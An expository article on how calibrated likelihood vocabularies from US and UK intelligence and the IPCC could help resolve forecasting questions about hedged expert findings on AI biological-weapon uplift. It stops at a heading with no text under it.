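# Using calibrated likelihood language to resolve forecasting questions about hedged expert findings on AI risk

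## Why are hedged expert statements hard to turn into yes or no?

A forecasting question asks about a future event. People assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and someone later settles the question by written rules. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold publish these questions, collect the probabilities and score them. Some questions concern the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as whether an AI system will help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each question has to end in a definite outcome, usually yes or no, but experts on these dangers mostly write in hedged terms. They report that a model "may" help an attacker, or that a risk "cannot be ruled out". Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, addressed a related problem by publishing lists that tie words such as "likely"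 to ranges of probability. How much those lists can help with AI is unclear, because a hedge in a safety report may not express a probability.

Suppose an AI developer writes in a safety report on a new model that "the model may provide uplift to novices". Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it as the ratio of people's performance on a task with the AI system to their performance with conventional tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means a fivefold improvement.

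Some months earlier, a platform had asked, "Will the developer report that this model provides uplift to novices?" A resolver, the person, panel or program that applies the question's rules, must decide. One resolver says yes. She reasons that safety reports nearly always hedge, so a positive finding would be worded this way, and that a developer whose tests found no uplift would have said so. Another resolver says no, because the question asked whether the developer would report that the model provides uplift, and "may provide" leaves open the possibility that it doesn't. Both have read the report carefully, and both readings seem reasonable.

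The two resolvers lack a rule about the word "may", and more information would not give them one. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could definitively tell whether the event in it happened. This question fails because a clairvoyant who had seen every word of the safety report in advance would still need a rule about "may".

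### From written rules to a score

Such a rule belongs in the resolution criteria, the written rules that say which evidence settles a question and how. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract because they define what forecasters are predicting and how they agree to be scored. The writer of a question defines its terms, sets a date and usually names a source. Forecasters enter probabilities, which they can revise until the question closes. The resolver then compares the evidence with the criteria and declares an outcome. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions, though the criteria for a few important ones name a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to decide the outcome. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides.

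A forecast's score depends on how the question is resolved. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, counts yes as 1 and no as 0 and squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave the invented question an 80% chance of yes would score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 under the first resolver and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 under the second. The second score is sixteen times as high, and the forecaster's knowledge of AI or biology does not explain the difference. Metaculus makes the same complaint more generally, saying that when a text supports two reasonable readings, one forecaster is likely to score poorly "through no fault of their own".

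The forecasts also become hard to interpret. Suppose every forecaster correctly expects the developer to write "may provide uplift", but half count that wording as a yes and forecast 95%, while the other half count it as a no and forecast 5%. The average is 50%, which looks like uncertainty about the model even though the forecasters all agree on what the report will say.

A resolver who finds no fair answer can annul the question, which closes it without an outcome and leaves every forecast on it unscored. Since April 2023, Metaculus has labelled such questions "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. Manifold's label is "N/A". The invented question would fall under "Annulled", since anyone can look up what the developer wrote. Annulment protects forecasters from an unlucky resolution, but it also discards everyone's work and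 gives people on the losing side a reason to claim ambiguity late. In a Manifold discussion titled *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one participant argues that traders should ask for clarification before they bet, and that pleading ambiguity afterwards "is no good". That seems right when the ambiguity was visible from the start, but it is harsher on people who had no reason to expect an answer hedged with "may".

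### What a source says and what is true

Besides disagreeing over a verb, the two resolvers are answering different kinds of question. The one who says yes infers from the report's wording what the tests must have shown about the model, while the one who says no considers only what the developer wrote.

Some forecasting questions are about a statement (what a named source will say), while others are about the world (whether something is true) and use sources only as evidence. Metaculus treats how many electoral votes a candidate wins "according to the Electoral College" as a question about a statement, because forecasters are predicting the official count itself. How many people in the United States die of COVID-19 in a year "according to the CDC", the national public health agency, is usually a question about the world, because people want the true number and accept the agency's figure as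 an approximation. Both questions use the phrase "according to", and Metaculus acknowledges that it is often unclear which kind the writer intended.

Whether a question asks about an event or about a source's report of it usually makes no difference, because good sources tend to report what is true. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a case where it did. Tradesports, a betting exchange, ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract's rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace, and the department declined to comment, citing national security. The exchange settled the contract as no, which was the correct answer to whether the department had confirmed the launch but not to whether the launch had happened. Gil does not think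 the contract's writers made an obvious mistake, since the department generally does report launches.

What an AI developer says about a model may not match what the model can do. A developer can decline to rule out uplift from a model that gives none, or keep quiet about a model that gives a great deal. One forecaster on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* expected at most a vague line about a "concerning" capacity, and perhaps not until later. The question is about what AI can do, but its creator still had to explain which laboratory announcements would count, because announcements were the most likely evidence.

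### Why anyone relies on the statements

A question writer could avoid much of this difficulty by asking about the world instead of expert wording, but for uplift there is seldom a good way to find out the answer. Waiting for an attack is clearly not a reasonable method. Even an attack wouldn't settle the question, because uplift is a comparison, and someone would still have to work out what the attacker could have done without the AI system.

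That leaves experiments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers from February 2026, explains why these are scarce. Researchers who test whether AI helps people build weapons may break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and publishing their results could be dangerous. So they often test harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, and hope that the results carry over. Much of the relevant data is classified, and some evaluators withhold their findings altogether.

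Trials also take considerable time and effort. In the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had the internet, and the rest had the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that such studies can take months to plan and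 run. Models now advance from week to week, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, so by the time a trial is finished, developers have usually replaced the models it tested.

The completed studies also disagree on a figure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and found those with AI 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This is far from the laboratory result, but the two need not conflict, since solving a problem on a screen and keeping cells alive in a dish are different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly. It also recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for different users, because a lone amateur may gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, while a state program gains less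 in relative terms but may still become more dangerous.

A resolver can't weigh all this evidence. Metaculus' guidelines rule out most questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve. Experts weigh the evidence in advance, sometimes using results that the public will never see, so it is reasonable to base a question on their assessment.

An expert's terms can be ambiguous even without the hedge. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), leading organizations use contradictory definitions of "uplift". RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute has reserved it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has on occasion used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison. A forecasting question that uses "uplift"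 without defining it takes on whichever meaning its source uses.

### Four things a hedge can express

The hedge comes next, and the resolver has to decide what it is hedging. "The model may provide uplift to novices" could stand in for any of these plainer sentences:

- Probability of an event: "There is a one-in-five chance that a novice will succeed with the model's help."
- Quality of the evidence: "We have run only one small trial."
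- Size of an effect: "The model helps novices a little."
- Caution of the author: "We would rather not promise that the model is harmless."

The strength of the evidence for an effect and the size of that effect vary independently. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, so few people finished the core tasks that the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. The model gave a probability of about 85% that AI assistance improves a novice's chances on a typical task. The estimated improvement was modest, about 1.4-fold, and the evidence for it was thin, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers those chances, to 2.62. "May provide uplift" would be a fair summary of these results. But a resolver who relied on the 85% would call it a yes, while one who relied on the trial's main outcome, where the AI group did no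 better, would call it a no.

Some fields have conventions for what their hedges refer to. Medical reviewers who use GRADE, a system for rating evidence, describe the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence with separate words. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) recommends saying that a treatment with a large effect "results in a large reduction" in an illness when the evidence is of high certainty, "likely results in" one when the certainty is moderate, and "may result in" one when it is low. In such a review, "may" therefore refers to the certainty of the evidence and can accompany a large effect. Sherman Kent, the CIA analyst who tried to standardize the language of intelligence estimates, used "may" differently. His *Words of Estimative Probability* lists it as a synonym of "possible", a word he wanted to keep for events that the analyst could not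 put odds on.

Grammar narrows the possible readings a little. *Intuition-Talk* explains that linguists distinguish "shields", which weaken the writer's commitment to a claim, from "approximators" such as "sort of", which make the claim itself less precise. "May" is a shield, so taken literally it doesn't indicate the size of an effect. Readers can still infer a small effect from it if they assume that an author with a dramatic result would have used stronger language.

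An author's caution is the hardest of the four to detect because no distinctive wording signals it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research in which speakers soften their words out of tact or to protect themselves from blame, as when a doctor calls a tumour "possibly" malignant but thinks it probably is. Such a hedge understates what the speaker believes. An AI developer's caution can have the opposite effect, leading it to keep treating a danger as possible when tests have not demonstrated it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated stronger safeguards as "a precautionary decision" because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give uplift to people with a basic scientific education. That wording explains why the company acted, but a resolver who translated it into a 20% or 60% chance of uplift would be supplying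 a number that Anthropic never gave.

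## How did intelligence agencies attach numbers to words?

American intelligence agencies ran into a similar ambiguity in March 1951, when they assessed whether the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies would attack Yugoslavia. They wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, a report that presents the agencies' joint view to senior officials, that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and the Board of National Estimates, a senior group that included Kent, had reviewed it before the agencies' representatives approved it.

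A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the authors had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board the same question, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The Board's disagreement troubled Kent more than the official's misreading. Its members had debated and approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in five months, and he wondered how many of the others had the same defect. The vagueness had probably made agreement easier, since members who thought an attack improbable and members who thought it very probable could both accept "serious possibility". A forecasting question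 about whether the estimate would call an attack more likely than not would have had no correct answer, because the members' own estimates of the odds fell on both sides of 50%.

### Kent's table

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, set out to give the vocabulary fixed meanings. In a 1964 essay, Kent used a briefing on aerial photographs of an airfield to explain which statements need this vocabulary. The length of the runway is a fact that the camera recorded. The 'military airfield' label is a judgment about something already true or false, and the evidence for it falls perhaps 10% short of certainty. It is harder still to judge whether the country will lengthen the runway, since its government may not have decided. Kent wanted analysts to express odds on both judgments wherever the evidence allowed it. Most findings about uplift resemble the judgment that the airfield is military,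 because the model either helps novices or it doesn't, and the testers are unsure which.

For the first version of their table, Kent and Foster collected eleven phrases that seemed to express eleven degrees of probability, then gave each one a number. They soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not recover the numbers from the words. For the second version, they started from the numbers and allowed only five steps between certainty and impossibility. The last column below gives the range that each of Kent's margins implies.

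| Kent's figure | Margin | Term | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | Certainty | 100% |
| 93% | give or take about 6% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| 75% | give or take about 12% | Probable | 63–87% |
| 50% | give or take about 10% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| 30% | give or take about 10% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| 7% | give or take about 5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| 0% | none | Impossibility | 0% |

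Kent called everything between the top and bottom rows "the general area of possibility". The implied ranges leave small gaps, such as at 61% and between 12% and 20%. He did not discuss these gaps, and he probably did not think of the edges as sharp, since he put "about" in front of every margin.

Analysts could not write whole reports with five phrases, so Kent accepted synonyms. "Likely", "we believe" and "we estimate" counted as "probable". "Highly likely" and "virtually certain" counted as "almost certain", while "unlikely", "improbable" and "we doubt" counted as "probably not". Combining synonyms created a new problem. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" could mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Kent thought this absurd. He argued that writers add "we believe" out of modesty, and that "likely" alone should set the odds. A resolver also needs a rule for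 sentences with two hedges, though not necessarily Kent's.

He was less sure how to express low probabilities of serious events. A 30% chance of something dangerous deserves attention, but an analyst who follows the table and writes "improbable" will probably sound dismissive. Kent's only advice was to use a few more words. His figures were also slightly inconsistent. The table centers "probably not" on 30%, but in his note to readers he explains its synonym "unlikely" as about one chance in four. Both figures are well within the same range, so the difference hardly matters to someone planning for a war, though it would matter to someone settling a bet on whether the analysts' figure was above 28%.

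### Poets and mathematicians

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table. A few pasted it on their office walls, CIA officers showed it in lectures at military colleges, and enthusiasts wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Other officials ignored it or laughed. Kent called the opponents who reasoned with him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and he admitted that he did not mean "poets" kindly.

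The poets thought that a writer on uncertain political matters could convey only a general impression. One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". They also defended phrases like "may well" and "distinctly possible", which Kent wanted to forbid. Kent's example was a sentence saying that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev "may well" have had some idea in the back of his mind. Adding "well" suggests higher odds, although the analyst lacks the evidence to write "probably". Kent called this fudging, and the poets invited him to write something without any.

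Kent's case seems stronger on that point, at least for anyone who later has to decide what the analyst claimed. But the poets had a better argument, which Kent conceded, that many readers are poets too. A table can change how analysts write estimates without affecting readers, who will go on taking "probable" to mean whatever it usually means to them. "I am not reconciled; I deplore it," Kent wrote. Researchers have since tested whether readers do ignore published definitions.

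The mathematicians also defined the same words differently from one another. Analysts who interpreted aerial photographs used "probable" to mean about what Kent meant by "almost certain", and "possible" to mean about what he meant by "probable". Military attachés graded reports from 1 to 6 and placed "possibly true" near the middle, a use of the word that Kent had hoped to prevent. Researchers on another project labelled some military units "firm", which sounds like certainty, but explained under questioning that they meant 90 to 95%. Although each group had defined its terms with some care, a reader who applied one group's definitions to another group's report would have misread it.

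An agreed vocabulary would also have been hard to enforce. The Director of Central Intelligence chaired the final review of each estimate and sometimes rewrote passages on the spot, and Kent doubted that anyone would tell the Director his wording was not allowed. Foster left early on, and Kent stopped seeking agreement. Instead he nagged his colleagues for more than a decade, a method he compared to guerrilla warfare.

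### The Defense Intelligence Agency prints percentages

Kent's most willing followers were military officers. General Daniel Graham, who had worked under him, reorganized the estimates of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US Department of Defense. The agency printed Kent's table inside the covers of the estimates, then tried putting the numbers in the text. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs this trial from declassified records and interviews.

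Much of the pressure came from readers. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman had complained for more than a year that intelligence reports didn't indicate how reliable their conclusions were. They particularly disliked phrases such as "it is believed". Inside the agencies, Graham and Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director in May 1976, were also frustrated with the usual terms. Wilson recalled that they thought intelligence analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could.

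In January 1976 DIA began adding a percentage and a letter to judgments in some of its reports, mainly its short notices on current events. The percentage gave the probability that the judgment was valid, and the letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low. An analyst who thought a judgment was probably true but had poor sources could therefore give it a high percentage and a C.

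At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most favored the percentages. They said the numbers increased their confidence in DIA's judgments and lent credibility to briefings based on them. They found the numbers most useful in reports on current events, less useful in longer-range estimates, and least useful in reference material. Readers showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July, DIA extended the percentages to every major judgment in the notices and dropped the letters.

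The response was favorable but weak evidence, because only about one reader in six replied, and people who liked the numbers may have been more inclined to answer. The survey also asked whether the percentages were useful, not whether readers understood them correctly or whether they were accurate. To check their accuracy, DIA would have had to record its judgments and see whether those marked 70% came true about 70% of the time, which forecasters call calibration. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote notices in this period, told Marchio that the agency did not track accuracy consistently and that some analysts had too little training.

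DIA kept printing percentages until at least August 1977 and probably, in some form, for about two more years. Marchio found no document explaining why it stopped. He gives most weight to the departures of Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, both of whom had wanted the numbers. Eugene Tighe, who then ran the agency until 1981, had earlier doubted that quantifying uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". Several analysts in the trial worried that a percentage would look more exact than the hunch behind it. The agencies were also busy with congressional investigations, budget cuts and a series of foreign crises.

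Demand for numerical estimates may never have been strong outside the Defense Department. In 1977, a CIA research center interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence and found them broadly content with "probably" and "likely", though they acknowledged that people understood the words differently. None of them cited the numerical experiments as a model. But in May 1978, the White House budget office reported that some Defense Department officials had singled out DIA's percentages for praise. Marchio's account suggests that the numbers served one group of readers fairly well and that few others missed them.

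### Directive 203

For the next 25 years, individual teams chose whether to use numbers. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space program had its own five-step scale, and at least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages. The agencies returned to the issue after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005, a presidential commission told them to develop routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. Soon afterwards, National Intelligence Estimates began to include a box that ranked the common terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" without giving percentages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008 but never approved them.

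In January 2015, ODNI made the percentages official policy in a new version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must choose a term from one of two parallel sets.

| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
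| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The two sets of terms mean the same thing, but a reader who finds "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next could reasonably suspect a difference. ODNI therefore strongly discourages analysts from mixing the sets and requires a disclaimer from those who do. Some terms have changed meaning since Kent's time. He treated "highly probable" as a synonym of "almost certain", at 87% or more, while in the directive it starts at 80% and is one step below "almost certain".

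Analysts may also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, which depends on the amount and quality of the source material, the logic of the argument and their understanding of the topic. The directive prohibits them from putting this confidence level in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. If an analyst wrote "We have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely," a reader might take "moderate" as a comment on the sources, or might think it weakens "unlikely" and pushes the probability of an attack up towards 50%. The analyst would instead write that an attack is unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is moderate, and why. DIA had drawn the same distinction in 1976 with its percentages and letters, which are harder to confuse than two descriptions in prose.

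ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015, but the ranges, the terms and the rule about confidence still match the text it first issued. One amendment changed the role of the ombuds, the official who hears complaints about biased or politicized analysis. Its printed date, January 21, 2022, must be a mistake, because the text refers to a memorandum from August of that year. The other amendment requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. The directive remains on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, although the archived copy carries a notice that the agencies' policies are under review. The Federation of American Scientists' list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement either.

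Analysts may not follow the table closely. One of them, writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports having written and edited thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the directive's framework. The same writer uses "quite unlikely" for anything below 30%, and neither the term nor the range is in the directive. The writer thinks that nobody can predict human behavior so finely and that the table makes analysts split hairs. This is a little unfair, since several of the ranges are 15 to 25 points wide. The remark about practice is more worrying for a resolver, though this is one person's experience. If analysts write "likely" without consulting the table, a resolver who looked the word up there would give their judgment a precision they never intended.

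### The UK yardstick

British analysts use a similar scale with some deliberate differences. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch, says its staff developed the first version in the early 2000s and that an updated form has since spread to the rest of the British intelligence community. The current version, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), whose web page lists no update since publication on March 24, 2025.

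| Range | Term |
|---|---|
| above 0% to about 5% | remote chance |
| about 10% to about 20% | highly unlikely |
| about 25% to about 35% | unlikely |
| about 40% to below 50% | realistic possibility |
| about 55% to about 75% | likely or probable |
| about 80% to about 90% | highly likely |
| about 95% to below 100% | almost certain |

According to the guidance, analysts write these words without the numbers because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than the analyst has. Some DIA analysts had the same worry in 1976. The British solution is to define the words numerically but keep the numbers out of the judgments. The yardstick's designers also drew on academic research to choose terms and ranges close to what an average reader already understands. This choice at least takes account of the poets' objection,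 because a reader who never sees the definitions should still understand the terms roughly as intended.

The gaps between the ranges serve the same purpose. Defence Intelligence says the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". If one term ended at exactly 20% and the next began there, readers might think analysts can tell 19% from 21%, which they generally can't.

Kent held that "possible" should never take an adjective, so he would have objected to "realistic possibility". The phrase is very close to "serious possibility", the wording that caused the confusion in 1951, but it now has a published range. A board member who put the chance of an attack at 20% and another who put it at 80% could not both have agreed to it if they had checked the yardstick. Much of the benefit of a likelihood scale may come during drafting, when a report's writers have to find out whether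 they agree with one another.

Like American analysts, UK analysts rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information behind a judgment, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex or unstable the situation is. They also include a statement of the main sources of uncertainty. The UK government's general standards for analysts allow other probability wording if the analyst explains what it means.

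### Where a number falls

If an analyst or a statistical model estimates a probability of 22%, 50% or 78%, Directive 203 has a term for it but the UK yardstick does not.

| Probability | Directive 203 | UK yardstick as published | UK yardstick after rounding to the nearest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | unlikely | gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely" | highly unlikely |
| 50% | roughly even chance | gap between "realistic possibility" and "likely" | still in the gap |
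| 78% | likely | gap between "likely" and "highly likely" | highly likely |

There are six such gaps, each about five points wide, so close to 30% of the probability scale has no British term. This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because most of the edges are approximate and people tend to estimate probabilities in round numbers. Every multiple of five from 5% to 95% has a term except 50%, so an analyst who thinks in steps of five will lack a term only when the chances seem exactly even. She must then either lean to one side or use wording from outside the yardstick and explain it.

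Calculated figures are harder to label because they often fall between the round numbers. The guidance gives no rule for rounding them, and the last column of the table shows only one reasonable way to do it. Rounding also makes the two countries' labels diverge. An American analyst would call 78% "likely" and 22% "unlikely", but in Britain they become "highly likely" and "highly unlikely". The 85% from the statistical model in the trial by Hong and colleagues is easier to label because it lies well inside "very likely" on the American scale and "highly likely" on the British one.

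Neighboring ranges in Directive 203 share an endpoint, which leaves no gaps but gives some probabilities two labels. A probability of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely", and one of exactly 20% is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The directive has no rule for which term takes precedence. People use these round numbers, so the overlap matters more than its size suggests. The IPCC's ranges overlap much more, by design. Sharp boundaries also exaggerate small changes. An analyst whose estimate rises from 79% to 81% must switch from "likely" to "very likely", while a colleague who moves from 56% to 79% can keep the same word.

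The scales differ most noticeably just below 50%. An American analyst who follows the directive would describe a 42% chance as "unlikely". A British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility", and Kent would have said the chances were about even. All three would be using their own scale correctly, but a reader who saw only the words might think they disagreed about the facts.

A resolver usually has to convert a published word back into a number, and can recover only a range. Suppose a question asks whether an agency will put the probability of some event above 50%. If the agency writes "likely", the question resolves yes on either scale, and if it writes "realistic possibility", the question resolves no. If it writes "roughly even chance", the resolver can't tell, because that term covers 45% to 55%. If the threshold were 60%, even "likely" would be too imprecise on both scales, because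 the agency's estimate could be 57% or 72%.

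## How does the IPCC separate likelihood from confidence?

American intelligence analysts must put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. IPCC authors also distinguish the two, but they start with the evidence and assign a probability last, if at all. This order suits them because a single IPCC report can draw on satellite records, climate models and studies of how farmers respond to drought, and much of this evidence gives no basis for a numerical probability.

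In the panel's first two assessments, chapter teams described uncertainty in different ways. Common guidance began with the third assessment, published in 2001. The current version, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), gives authors two measures. Confidence expresses in words how valid a finding is, and likelihood expresses how probable an outcome is.

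### From evidence to a rating

An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high, meaning agreement among the scientists who study the question rather than among the team's own members. Agreement can differ from the consistency of the evidence, since a dozen weak studies may all reach the same result without convincing the field. The team explains in the chapter how it reached both ratings.

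Next, the team combines its ratings of evidence and agreement into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with more robust evidence and greater agreement, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level. The ratings form a grid of nine combinations, and what the team should report depends on which combination applies to the finding.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
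|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | confidence or likelihood, if possible | confidence or likelihood, if possible | confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | no specific rule | no specific rule | confidence or likelihood, if possible |
| Low agreement | the two ratings only | no specific rule | confidence or likelihood, if possible |

A team that can't assign a confidence level reports its ratings of evidence and agreement, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". According to a later explanation of the guidance, teams should also assign confidence to findings in the three cells without a rule whenever they can.

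The team states a likelihood only if it can quantify the uncertainty, using statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. If researchers know only that a quantity will rise, or only its order of magnitude, the team states only its confidence. If they can estimate the odds of an event, the team can choose a likelihood term. If they have a full probability distribution, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that the team report the distribution or its percentiles instead of a likelihood term.

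The IPCC's guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. As one remedy, it suggests that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts. Doing this would have shown Kent's Board of National Estimates much sooner that its members disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant.

Some IPCC findings carry both measures. One describes an abrupt transition or collapse of the Atlantic's main system of overturning currents this century as "very unlikely", followed by "high confidence" in brackets. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less, and "high confidence" rates the basis for that judgment. Directive 203 forbids combining the two measures in one sentence, although the IPCC's brackets make it harder to mistake the confidence level for part of the odds.

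IPCC authors normally assign a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence, and they may then leave the confidence level unstated. A "likely" with no confidence rating therefore implies at least high confidence, and a team with lower confidence has to state its rating.

### Ranges inside ranges

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms and three optional ones, marked here with an asterisk.

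| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | at least 99% |
| extremely likely* | at least 95% |
| very likely | at least 90% |
| likely | at least 66% |
| more likely than not* | above 50% |
| about as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| unlikely | at most 33% |
| very unlikely | at most 10% |
| extremely unlikely* | at most 5% |
| exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The IPCC's "likely" covers probabilities from 66% to 100%, so it includes "very likely" (90% to 100%), "extremely likely" and "virtually certain". The terms below the midpoint nest in the same way, with "very unlikely" inside "unlikely". Directive 203 instead gives each term a separate band, so an event with an 85% chance is "very likely" and not "likely".

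This difference matters when authors distrust their own calculations. Suppose a set of climate models gives a 93% chance of some outcome, but the team suspects that the models share a flaw. The team can write "likely" instead of "very likely", which weakens the claim but still allows for 93%. An intelligence analyst who made the same change would be asserting a probability between 55% and 80%, which excludes the original estimate.

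The two designs also lead to different answers to forecasting questions about whether a source gives an event a probability at or above some threshold.

| Source writes | Threshold | IPCC scale | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 66% or more | yes | can't tell |
| "likely" | 85% or more | can't tell | no |
| "very likely" | 85% or more | yes | can't tell |
| "very likely" | 97% or more | can't tell | no |

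On the IPCC scale, "likely" can settle such a question as yes for thresholds up to 66%, but it leaves higher thresholds open and can never settle the question as no. Only a lower term, such as "unlikely", could show that the source's estimate was below the threshold. The directive's "likely" settles the question as yes for thresholds up to 55% and as no for those above 80%, but leaves thresholds in between open. A yes at exactly 66% on the IPCC scale is less certain, because Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the scale's boundaries as "fuzzy".

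Readers may still infer an upper limit on the probability. Teams are supposed to choose the most informative wording, so a team that wrote "likely" presumably couldn't support "very likely". This is a sensible guess about what the team thinks, but a resolver who treated it as part of the definition would misread any team that had switched to a weaker term because it distrusted its models.

Some questions use a term as the threshold instead of a number, such as "at least likely". If an IPCC report uses "very likely", the answer is yes, because the IPCC's range for "likely" includes its range for "very likely". If an intelligence agency uses "very likely", the answer is also yes, provided that "at least" refers to the order of the terms. If the question says only "likely", the agency's "very likely" is a problem because it falls outside the agency's range for "likely". A source that gives a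 figure of 60% is also difficult, because the event is "likely" under the directive but only "more likely than not" or "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale.

The 85% probability of a benefit from AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues is "very likely" under Directive 203 but only "likely" on the IPCC's scale. An author following the IPCC's steps might use neither term, because she would probably call the evidence from a single trial "limited". If she did write "likely", she would have to add that her confidence was low or medium.

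### Weak evidence, settled facts and rare disasters

Low confidence in a finding means that the case for it is poor, not that the finding is improbable. If authors have low confidence that storms in a region will intensify, the storms may still intensify. Mastrandrea and colleagues want teams to reserve low and very low confidence for areas of major concern and to explain why they are presenting the finding. They also tell teams not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The phrase means a probability of 33–66%, which needs support like any other probability, so a team that doesn't know should report its ratings of the evidence and agreement instead.

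IPCC authors may state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. In 2007, the panel's physical science group called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal" and attached no probability. In the same summary, it judged that the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. The first statement is stronger, but a resolver who searched the summary for likelihood terms would find only the second. A question about whether the IPCC will call something "at least very likely" therefore needs a rule for plain assertions. That rule would not be simple to write, because an unqualified sentence may also be background that the authors never rated. One IPCC author has asked where the boundary lies between established fact and "very high confidence".

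A small chance of a grave outcome can matter more than a large chance of a mild one, so Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage teams to describe the tails of a distribution (its extreme, improbable values), with numbers if they have them and in words if they don't. They also let teams rate a finding's cause and effect separately. A team might doubt that an ice sheet will collapse this century but be nearly certain that a collapse would raise the sea by several metres. A single rating for the whole chain would be low and would hide the part that the team knows well. This guidance is more practical than Kent's advice to spend a few more words on dangerous events with low odds.

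The IPCC also suggests giving the probability of both outcomes, since people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

### What authors do with the scales

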